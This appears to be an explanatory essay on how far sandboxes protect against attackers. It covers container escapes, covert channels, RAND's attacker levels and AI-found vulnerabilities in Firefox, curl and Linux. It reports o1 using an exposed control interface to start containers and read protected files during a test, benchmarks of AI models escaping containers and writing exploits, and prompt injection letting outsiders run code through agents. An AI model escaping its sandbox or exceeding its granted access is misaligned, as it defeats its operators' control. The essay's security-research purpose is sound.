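# How much protection a sandbox gives against attackers who exploit software flaws

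## What does a sandbox promise, and against which attackers?

A sandbox limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. People use sandboxes to run code they do not trust, such as scripts on a web page, a customer's program on a rented computer, or commands that an AI system has written. The software and hardware that enforce these limits have flaws, and the limits hold only while no attacker inside the sandbox finds a flaw they can use. The protection a sandbox gives therefore depends partly on who the attacker is.

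### One container and one file

A program in a container might be allowed to run any code but forbidden to read one particular file on the host, the machine outside the container. A container is a sandbox whose programs share the host's kernel but see only their own files, processes and network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices for every program. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tests AI models in this kind of setup. The model gets a command line inside a container and succeeds if it returns a string of text from a file on the host.

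An **escape** is an action that gives the program access the sandbox should deny. Reading a file the sandbox should block is an escape, however the program does it, but crashing the container is not.

The route will run through a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone break a security rule. It might be a mistake in how the kernel handles memory, or an administrator's decision to give the container access to a host directory it doesn't need. In the second case, all the code may be correct. While building their test, Marchand and colleagues found four unplanned routes to the file, two of which used default login credentials. Definitions of "vulnerability" vary, and one in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, uses the phrase "known weakness", which would exclude flaws that nobody has reported yet.

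An attacker who knows that the kernel mishandles memory still needs a way to use that flaw to read the file. An **exploit** is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain something the attacker was denied. If there are several barriers, the attacker may need an exploit chain, in which each exploit gets past one of them.

A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. A **known flaw**, or n-day, is public but still unpatched on some machines. Known flaws can stay useful to attackers for years. A report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting the weights of AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) gives examples. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws that had been publicly listed between 2010 and 2012. The breach of LastPass, a password manager,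 began with a flaw whose patch was more than two years old. Prompt updating would have protected the file in our example against either sort of attacker, but not against a zero-day.

Two more terms describe where such flaws matter. The **trusted computing base** is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the sandbox to hold. For the container, it includes the host's kernel, the software that sets the container up, and the processor; other kinds of sandbox have different bases. The **attack surface** is the part of that base that the confined program can reach with input of its choosing. A kernel component that the container cannot call is part of the base but not the attack surface. General glossaries define the term more broadly. AMU Edge's *Cybersecurity Terms and Definitions* includes every way an adversary can enter a system and do damage. RAND quotes the security researcher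 Mark Dowd as saying that, to a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just ..."

### Three promises

An owner might want a sandbox to do more than keep one file secret. A sandbox can promise that the program cannot change anything outside, read anything outside, or send information outside. It can easily keep one of these promises without keeping the others. For example, a container that gives its program a read-only copy of the host's files prevents changes but still allows reading. A container with an internet connection does not make the third promise. Marchand and colleagues gave their container a connection, so their test covers only reading.

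The third promise matters most when the program needs the secret to do its job. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. He thought designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading or modifying the customer's other data, but leaks were harder to prevent. They are also harder to notice than wrong answers, because a service that passes the input to its owner usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of making such leaks impossible the "confinement problem".

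Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing to a file in the owner's directory, but others are not. The service can encode a few bits in the bill it sends. If the system forbids writing to a file while another program is reading it, a service that can only read the file can signal by opening and closing it, because a second program can tell whether the file is free. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the slowdown. That last channel is noisy, but with suitable coding the service can send data through it reliably, though slowly, as long as its load has any effect on the machine.

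Lampson could state a rule that is sufficient to stop all this: a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He also called it impractical, since even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor (roughly, what is now the kernel). His replacement lets a confined program call another program only if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and a trustworthy supervisor must block every possible channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could identify all the channels rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, the ones that nobody intended to carry information, he offered a cheaper fallback, which was to limit how much they can carry. (Side channels, through which information leaks by timing or other physical effects, are close relatives.)

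So the third promise is often a matter of degree, and its value depends on the size of the secret. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, applies the same idea to model weights. It puts a physical limit on the outbound bandwidth of the enclaves that hold the weights, to keep the weights inside even if other defences fail. This is sensible because frontier models' weights run to terabytes, but it would do very little to protect a file that holds one password.

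Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the classic account of how to keep the first two promises, is a year older. It reported to the US Air Force on how to share one computer among users with different security clearances. Its central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and permissions such as "read" in the cells. In the running example, the cell for the confined program and the host's file is empty, so the sandbox must deny the program any access to that file.

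Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

The second requirement implies that any program that runs without the check becomes part of the "security apparatus" and must meet the other two requirements. This later became the idea of the trusted computing base. Anderson applied it to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but for input and output the program called on the supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. Even if the supervisor is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software, and attackers had already broken into it several times. A container has much the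 same structure, since the confined program repeatedly calls on a shared, powerful kernel to do things for it.

Even a perfect reference monitor does not guarantee the third promise. In Lampson's file-locking example, the service only reads a file it has permission to read, so every check passes.

### Secure against whom?

**Assurance** is confidence, justified by stated evidence, that a system has a stated security property. NIST's definition, reproduced in *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, adds that assurance is typically relative to a set of specific claims. "This container keeps the file secret" is not specific enough, because it leaves out the threat model, which states what the attacker can do, knows and wants. A correctly configured container may be enough against a buggy script. Against an attacker with a collection of public exploits, it also needs prompt patching. Patching does not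 help against a kernel zero-day, and no property of the container helps against an attacker who bribes the administrator.

Anderson made defining the threats the first step in building a secure system. He argued that the systems of 1972 were weak because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. He also doubted the value of testing, because a system's security remains unknown even if a team of hired attackers fails to break in.

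Marchand and colleagues are unusually explicit about their threat model. Their attacker has a command line and, in most tasks, full administrative rights inside the container. It knows that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape. Nobody monitors it, so it does not need to hide. The test excludes leaks through hardware, attacks on the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own kernels) and attempts to persuade a human operator to help. Each of the 18 tasks contains a weakness of a documented class with a working exploit already on record. Failure on all 18 would therefore show that a model could not use those weaknesses under those conditions, but not whether it could find a new one.

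### RAND's scale of attackers

The term "skilled attacker" is vague, so RAND's 2024 report, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each category includes the capacities of those below it. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, where each level is the security a system needs against the corresponding category.

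| Category | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
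| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The wording of the levels weakens towards the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

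A single container, however well configured, does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL3, which is two independent layers of security. The benchmark rises to four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND sets it this high because, from SL3 upwards, it says defenders must assume that the attacker has unexpected access or capabilities, including zero-days.

RAND has not changed the attacker categories since. It made minor corrections to the report in June 2024, and another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), reprinted the five definitions unchanged. The 2024 levels are now called "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5), and there is a new set for protecting research know-how (ISL1 to ISL5). The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from a separate non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, which builds on RAND's top level and hopes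 to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

Even a flawless sandbox would not, on its own, bring an organisation to any particular level on RAND's scale. RAND designed the scale around the theft of model weights and listed 38 ways to steal them, in nine categories. Running unauthorised code is one of those categories, and strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

A second difficulty, which has grown since 2024, is that the scale measures attackers in people, months and dollars, as if these rose together. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, many attempts by an AI model to escape a container cost about one dollar each, so an amateur's $1,000 would pay for hundreds. This suggests that budget has become a poorer guide to capability than it was when RAND drew up the table, although the attempts were against known classes of weakness and so do not show that an amateur can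 match a state.

### When the attacker starts inside

Most attackers have to get their code running inside a sandbox before they can try to escape it. If a web server runs inside the container, an outsider who wants the file on the host first needs an exploit against the server to run commands in the container, and then another to get out. The defender may have patched either flaw or may notice either attack.

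An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line, skips the first step because its operator deliberately lets it write and run programs. Marchand and colleagues write that initial access "is not a barrier in this threat model", so the remaining question is whether the agent can get out. Even if the agent has no hostile aims of its own, hostile text in a web page or document it reads can override its instructions and let an outsider run code in the container without exploiting any flaw in the container's software.

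This also changes the attack surface. An outsider can send the web server only the kinds of request it accepts, but a program that runs arbitrary code can make any call the container's settings allow, with any input, any number of times. Even so, much of the open-source agent software and local developer tooling relies on standard containers, according to Marchand and colleagues, while the largest AI service providers typically use stronger isolation.

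Anderson's study contrasted the outsider, who must break in, with the "malicious user", who has legitimate access to the machine and may run his own programs. The systems of 1972 failed most often against malicious users. Thiergart and colleagues similarly class misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

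A mild version had already happened by 2024. Marchand and colleagues describe an episode that OpenAI reported from a hacking test of its model o1. The model scanned the network and found an exposed interface for controlling containers on the machine hosting the test. It used the interface to start its own containers and read protected files.

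## How many exploitable flaws remain in well-tested software?

OpenAI's o1 used a control interface that somebody had left exposed, so it didn't need a flaw in any code. If a sandbox is configured correctly, an attacker inside it has to find a flaw in the software that enforces it, such as a kernel or a browser. Engineers have tested much of that software for decades, and until 2026 it was reasonable to think that few serious flaws were left in the best of it. AI models then searched it on a large scale and found far more than anyone had been finding before. It is harder to say how many of these flaws an attacker could use to get out of a sandbox.

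### Flaws per thousand lines of code

**Defect density** is the number of flaws in a program per thousand lines of code. Curl, a program and library for moving data over the internet, is a convenient example because its lead developer, Stenberg, publishes the numbers. According to his *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since January in about 185,000 lines of code, or about 0.44 per thousand lines.

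Like every count of this kind, the 81 is a lower bound, because it includes only the flaws that somebody found. How close it comes to the true number depends on how hard people have looked. In May, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL*, curl's developers confirmed one of five findings from a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected organisations. In June a security engineer spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues, one of which curl's developers treated as a confirmed vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

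In the same message, Stenberg counted 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, so those two results did not mean that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that another 22 were due in October, including one rated "high", a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. Before that release, curl had made 215 security fixes in almost thirty years, and roughly a third of all its known vulnerabilities came to light in 2026.

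The figure also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. During 2026 Stenberg's team raised its threshold for the lowest severity and now files more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, so the old rule would have given a higher count. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't, would have prevented only 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities. Most of the AI results below concern memory errors, and a search limited to those would have missed most of curl's vulnerabilities.

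Nor is 0.44 an estimate of what is left, since curl fixes the vulnerabilities it confirms.

### Crash, vulnerability, exploit, chain

Crashes, vulnerabilities, working exploits and complete exploit chains are different things, though headlines about AI and security tend to treat them as the same. A crash shows only that some input makes a program fail, which may not help an attacker, and a vulnerability can exist without causing a crash.

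A working exploit against Firefox can fall well short of the complete chain of exploits needed to take over a computer. The browser runs each website in its own process, which has few privileges. An exploit against the part of Firefox that runs a page's scripts gives the attacker control of only that process. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker needs at least one more exploit, against either the more privileged "parent" process or the operating system. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) that a single serious bug is therefore usually not enough to compromise the browser.

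The most important number for a sandbox is how many complete exploit chains are available to a given attacker, but almost all published figures count crashes, vulnerabilities or single exploits.

### Firefox

Mozilla has an internal team that attacks its browser, pays outsiders for bug reports, and has long used **fuzzing**, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures. These efforts led to between 17 and 31 security fixes a month in 2025, and 258 over the year, according to Mozilla's chart as transcribed by Willison (2026) in a post also called *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In 2026, Mozilla made 25 fixes in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, far more in that last month than in all of 2025.

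The rise began when Anthropic scanned Firefox with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The scan led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla then built its own system, which asks a model to find a bug in a single file. The model must write and run a test that triggers the bug, which weeds out plausible but wrong reports. Access to Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150 alone. Mozilla broke down April's total as follows, though it gave the three middle rows only as rough thirds of 111.

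| Source of the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and Mozilla's other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

AI models used by Mozilla accounted for about four fifths of the fixes. The outside reports alone exceeded the total from all sources in any month of 2025.

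Of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. "High" means that normal behaviour, like visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A "moderate" flaw would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Mozilla rated none of the flaws "critical", a label it reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. It makes no technical distinction between critical and high, so the lack of critical ratings doesn't mean the flaws are less serious.

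Nobody knows how many of the 180 vulnerabilities would have worked in an attack, because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out. It bases the rating on symptoms, mostly types of memory error that a checking tool reports, and assumes that somebody could exploit any flaw with those symptoms given enough effort. This is a sensible rule for a defender with limited time.

Mozilla published twelve of the bug reports earlier than usual. One flaw was 15 years old and another 20. Several would help an attacker escape the sandboxed process, and for these the test assumes that the attacker already controls that process. Mozilla simulates this by letting the model rewrite Firefox's own code, as long as the rewritten part runs only inside the sandbox. Another flaw lets a compromised process send an image for the parent process to decode, which would lead to an escape only if the image decoder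 also had a flaw. Mozilla says it chose the twelve somewhat arbitrarily, so they can't be used to estimate the mix of flaws among the other 411.

Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code. At a round figure of 20 million, the 585 fixes from January to April come to about 0.03 per thousand lines, a fifteenth of curl's figure. This doesn't show that Firefox's code is fifteen times cleaner, because Mozilla's AI system has concentrated on selected files and functions, and much of the code has had little of this kind of search. The line count also includes tests and tools that never process hostile web pages. Even at 0.03 per thousand lines, a program of that size had hundreds of flaws, and an attacker needs only one for each barrier.

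The low, steady rate of fixes over the previous year reflected the limits of Mozilla's search. Mozilla fixed 20 security flaws in December 2025, when many of the flaws it fixed the following April, including the two oldest, were already in the code. Mozilla says it still hasn't found all the flaws. It also argues that their number is finite, a claim that only the pattern of later discoveries can test.

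### How often a flaw becomes an exploit

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also tested how far the company's models could get from a crash towards a complete chain. They took about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important free software. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a project accepts input, and graded the worst crash it caused from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next).

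Opus 4.6 and a sibling model each caused between 250 and 275 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a single crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets. That is about one success for every 700 runs, or one for every sixty crashes. Each entry point was run only once, so ten is again a lower bound, but the ratio suggests that crash counts overstate how many flaws an attacker can use to take full control.

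The results for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, were milder. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at some hundreds of dollars each. The most serious was a 27-year-old mistake in networking code that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. This is a serious problem for a firewall, but it gives the attacker no access to anything. If the model could find nothing worse in a thousand runs, OpenBSD did rather well. FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, had a 16-year-old flaw that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily exploit it.

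One test measured exploitation separately from discovery by giving Mythos Preview vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part that runs a page's scripts. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway another 29 times. These figures count attempts rather than distinct flaws. The target was a test program that imitated one Firefox process without the browser's process sandbox or other defences. In the real browser, a successful exploit would still have left the attacker confined to the sandbox.

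*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and automatic checks score its progress. V8 has its own small sandbox, which isolates the memory holding a page's data. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview reliably got past this inner sandbox, in over half of the cases. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects, V8 and the Linux kernel.

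| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz projects: targets fully controlled | 0 | 10 | No flaw supplied; one run on each of 7,000 entry points |
| Firefox 147 engine: successful attempts | 2 | 181 | Flaws supplied; no process sandbox |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited, of 41 | 0 | 21 | Flaw and patch supplied; V8's inner sandbox active |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, of 898 | 15 | 157 | Flaw supplied; two hours; optional defences off |

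In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about 17% of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited under 2% of the same flaws. Whether a flaw is exploitable therefore depends on the attacker as well as the code. Unchanged software can have more exploitable flaws when a better attacker appears, so vendors may need to reassess old bugs they had judged too hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also reached the goal on 69 further tasks through a flaw other than the one supplied. Attackers in the container tests of Marchand and colleagues similarly had routes that nobody had planned.

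There is less evidence of complete exploit chains. Carlini and colleagues report one web browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They withheld the details in April because the flaws were unpatched. On Linux, the model combined known kernel flaws into an exploit that gives an ordinary user full administrative rights, in under a day and for under $2,000. In a virtual machine monitor, it could corrupt the host's memory from inside a guest but could not produce a working exploit.

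### The totals from Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives its Mythos Preview model to organisations that maintain important software. After one month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately used the model to scan more than a thousand open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

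Only that last group has had much checking. By late May reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 reports and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Anthropic applied the second percentage to the whole group and expected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes that the unreviewed reports are as accurate as the reviewed ones.

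By 2 November the number of candidates had grown to 37,966, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, which also covers its other models. Outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of these (6,376) and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed (6,009). The confirmed bugs include some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because the code isn't normally reachable. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, and it knew of 629.

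Even when more than 90% of reports are true positives, many may describe ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, as happened with curl. In November Anthropic's automated scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it rated low and one medium. Stenberg's team agreed that 41 of them (91%, in line with Anthropic's figure) described a genuine problem, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all low, and classed the other 36 as "just bugs". Curl's 11% acceptance rate is not a sound estimate for all 37,966 candidates, because the reports to curl were nearly all of low severity and Anthropic's human reviewers concentrate on the serious candidates.

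The largest total is also the hardest to assess. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's open-source work added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* notes that the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher. Nobody can convert the 129,000 into a density or a number of usable exploits without the size of the code and a common standard for what the partners counted.

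### The Linux kernel and CVE numbers

Every container on a Linux machine depends on the Linux kernel. Anthropic's dashboard lists two kernel flaws whose details are now public. Both are memory errors rated high severity, and according to their descriptions, they let a local user gain greater privileges. A program in a container is in a similar position to a local user, so flaws of this type could help it escape if the container's settings let it reach the faulty code.

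The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many exploitable flaws the kernel has. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each published flaw a number. The kernel's own developers have issued its numbers since February 2024, and they are deliberately overcautious. Almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, and the developers can rarely tell when they fix it, so they give a number to nearly every fix that could affect security. This produces thousands of kernel CVEs a year. Many concern drivers for hardware that a given server doesn't have, and nobody has shown an exploit for most of the CVEs. Open reports from automated testing are also a poor measure. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzbot, has for years had hundreds of unresolved crash reports at any one time, and nobody has yet sorted these crashes into harmless and dangerous.

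Other numbering practices distort CVE counts in both directions. Four of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE numbers each. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds internally, and for Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three numbers, so counting CVEs would have missed almost all of April's surge.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses CVE counts to criticize Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year, and knew of only two that attackers had used. These counts are a fair check on publicity but weak evidence of how many flaws exist, because most of the findings are not yet public and attackers have many older flaws to choose from. VulnCheck makes a stronger point about the quality of the findings. Anthropic marked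 about 1,650 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn in its records, while the claimed rate of true positives rose.

### Schneier's objections

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, called the April result "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), and thought the technology would favour defenders who could patch quickly. By June he had become suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He also said that there was something "fishy" about data in which almost nothing had a patch, and that Mythos Preview was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

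Anthropic keeps unpatched flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers. It instead publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each report, so that anyone can later check that the report existed on that date. But as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, a fingerprint proves nothing about the report's contents. Mozilla has provided much better evidence. It published actual bug reports, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort, which would be unlikely if the flaws weren't real. Although Mozilla collaborated with Anthropic, the claim that the model found hundreds of real flaws in Firefox seems solid. This evidence doesn't confirm the totals from other partners, who have published far less.

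To assess the quality of its data, Anthropic first had hired security contractors check 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. In the larger review in May, reviewers found 1,587 reports to be real. The model had rated all of these high or critical, but only 69% kept such a rating after review. The samples may differ in ways that Anthropic hasn't described, but Schneier had some reason to distrust projections from the early figure.

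The evidence supports his claim about other models better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In the test of 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many basic crashes as Anthropic's older models, and Carlini and colleagues describe the publicly available models as "extremely competent" at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's count rose from 22 flaws to 271 between two scans, but Mozilla credits improvements in its own methods as well as the change of model. On curl, the May scan with Mythos Preview and the June review presumably using OpenAI's models each led to one confirmed vulnerability.

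The gap is much wider for exploits, at least on the benchmarks. ExploitBench checked the transcripts from Anthropic's runs, and under the standard set-up no model other than Mythos Preview fully exploited any of the 41 flaws. A competitor using its own private tools fully exploited two. Mythos Preview was less of an outlier on the kernel, since Cheng and colleagues note that one other model in ExploitGym also produced kernel exploits frequently.

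## Can the flaws run out, and what do discovery rates say about those left?

How much Mozilla hinders attackers by fixing a flaw in Firefox depends on how many flaws are left. If there are a few hundred, a determined defender could find nearly all of them, and the sandbox around each web page would become very hard to escape. If there are hundreds of thousands, each fix will make almost no difference to attackers. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but researchers can estimate how many remain from the rate of new finds and from **rediscovery**, which is when two parties independently find the same vulnerability. There are also theoretical arguments about whether the flaws can run out.

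### Dense or sparse?

Security writers usually ask whether vulnerabilities are "dense" or "sparse". Dan Geer, who worked for In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the CIA, took the question from Schneier. He reasoned that each fix significantly reduces the total if vulnerabilities are sparse, but that finding and fixing one more wastes money if they are dense. A reader quotes his reasoning in a comment under Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015).

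*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) reports that Geer leaned towards thinking vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Schneier called them plentiful but "not uniformly distributed", so that removing the easy ones still improves security a great deal.

Robert Graham objected to the choice itself in a 2016 post on his blog, Errata Security. He thought that vulnerabilities were sparse in any one program, but that the world contains an enormous amount of code, which changes faster than anyone can fix it. On this view, intensive searching has made Chrome and OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library) safer, while searching random internet-connected gadgets hardly changes the total number of flaws. As part of his evidence, Graham compared prices. A working attack on an iPhone could earn a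 hacker $1 million in 2016, whereas fifteen years earlier flaws in Windows were so easy to find that the US National Security Agency didn't pay for them.

Graham's distinction is useful for sandboxes because an attacker inside a container needs a flaw in the attack surface, which might be a few hundred functions of one kernel. They can't pick a target from all the software in the world. The relevant question is therefore whether flaws can run out in one heavily searched program, although that program may also change every day.

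### The argument from computability

Spring reaches a much stronger conclusion, that every piece of modern software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. He recommends that defenders stop hoping to find every flaw and focus on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in.

His argument starts with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. "Never breaks its security rules" is such a property, so no method can decide it for all programs.

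Spring connects security to the halting problem through a function v(m, n, i), which equals 1 if state i of program m, started with input n, is secure, and 2 if it isn't. He argues that defining v requires knowing how many states the program passes through. The program stops if that number is finite and runs forever if it is infinite. Anyone who could compute v for every program could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

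This shows at most that no single method works for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program has endless flaws, or even one. A program that reads no input, prints "hello" and stops has no vulnerabilities under any ordinary security rule, as a reader can check in a few seconds. Spring partly agrees, since he accepts that v could exist for a particular program that somebody has watched run to its end. He also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". No method can decide which programs halt, but there are only countably many programs.

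However, the number of flaws in one fixed version of a program, under one fixed set of security rules, must be finite if a correct version exists and we count flaws by the edits needed to remove them. Source code is a finite text, so a finite number of edits would turn the current version into the correct one. We can't tell from this whether the number is ten or a million.

Spring's better argument is that a program has too many possible states to check. He admits that the number is finite for an isolated computer with 4 GB of memory. But a program that can use 3.5 GB of it has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, and searching even 10^77 is infeasible. Even if a proof could reduce every kilobyte of memory to a single statement, about 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain. A network connection makes checking harder still because it supplies unlimited input.

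Spring is right that nobody can test a large program exhaustively, but these are numbers of states, not flaws. One missing length check can make an astronomical number of states insecure, and adding one line can make them all safe again. A defender can also rule out a kind of flaw without visiting every state. Spring's own example is a Windows component that passes network traffic between virtual machines. Microsoft eliminated many classes of flaw from it by proving properties of the code that reads incoming data.

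The part of Spring's argument that still holds is that we can't know ordinary software has no flaws left just because a search finds no more.

### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Mozilla took nearly the opposite position in April 2026, writing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could soon find them all. It argued that Firefox's complexity has limits because the browser has a modular design meant to let people reason about it. Mythos Preview had found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Mozilla knew of no kind of bug that people could find but the model couldn't. Attackers have long benefited from flaws that only skilled people could find, because an attacker can spend months looking for just one. That advantage shrinks if machines find those flaws cheaply.

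Any one version of Firefox almost certainly has a finite number of defects, for the reason given above, but it is much less certain that defenders can find them all. Flaws that neither people nor current models can find would be missing from both sets of results, so the close match between the two sets isn't evidence that no such flaws exist. Mozilla also admits that it hasn't found all the defects yet.

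The other difficulty is that new code adds flaws. Suppose developers add a new flaws a year, and searchers find and fix a share s of the existing flaws per year. The number of flaws then settles at a/s, where additions and removals balance. With 200 new flaws a year and s = 0.5, Firefox would settle at about 400 flaws. If searchers worked four times as fast, it would settle at about 100. Mozilla plans to have its AI system scan every change as it arrives, which is sensible because it would catch some flaws before they ship. But in a footnote to its April post, Mozilla also warned that AI-written code might outgrow human comprehension, with bugs becoming more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

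A developer can also remove a whole class of flaws without finding each one. Researchers had escaped Firefox's process sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in the privileged parent process. Prototypes are shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by making the parent process's prototypes unchangeable by default. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts at this kind of escape, all of which failed.

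### Firefox since April 2026

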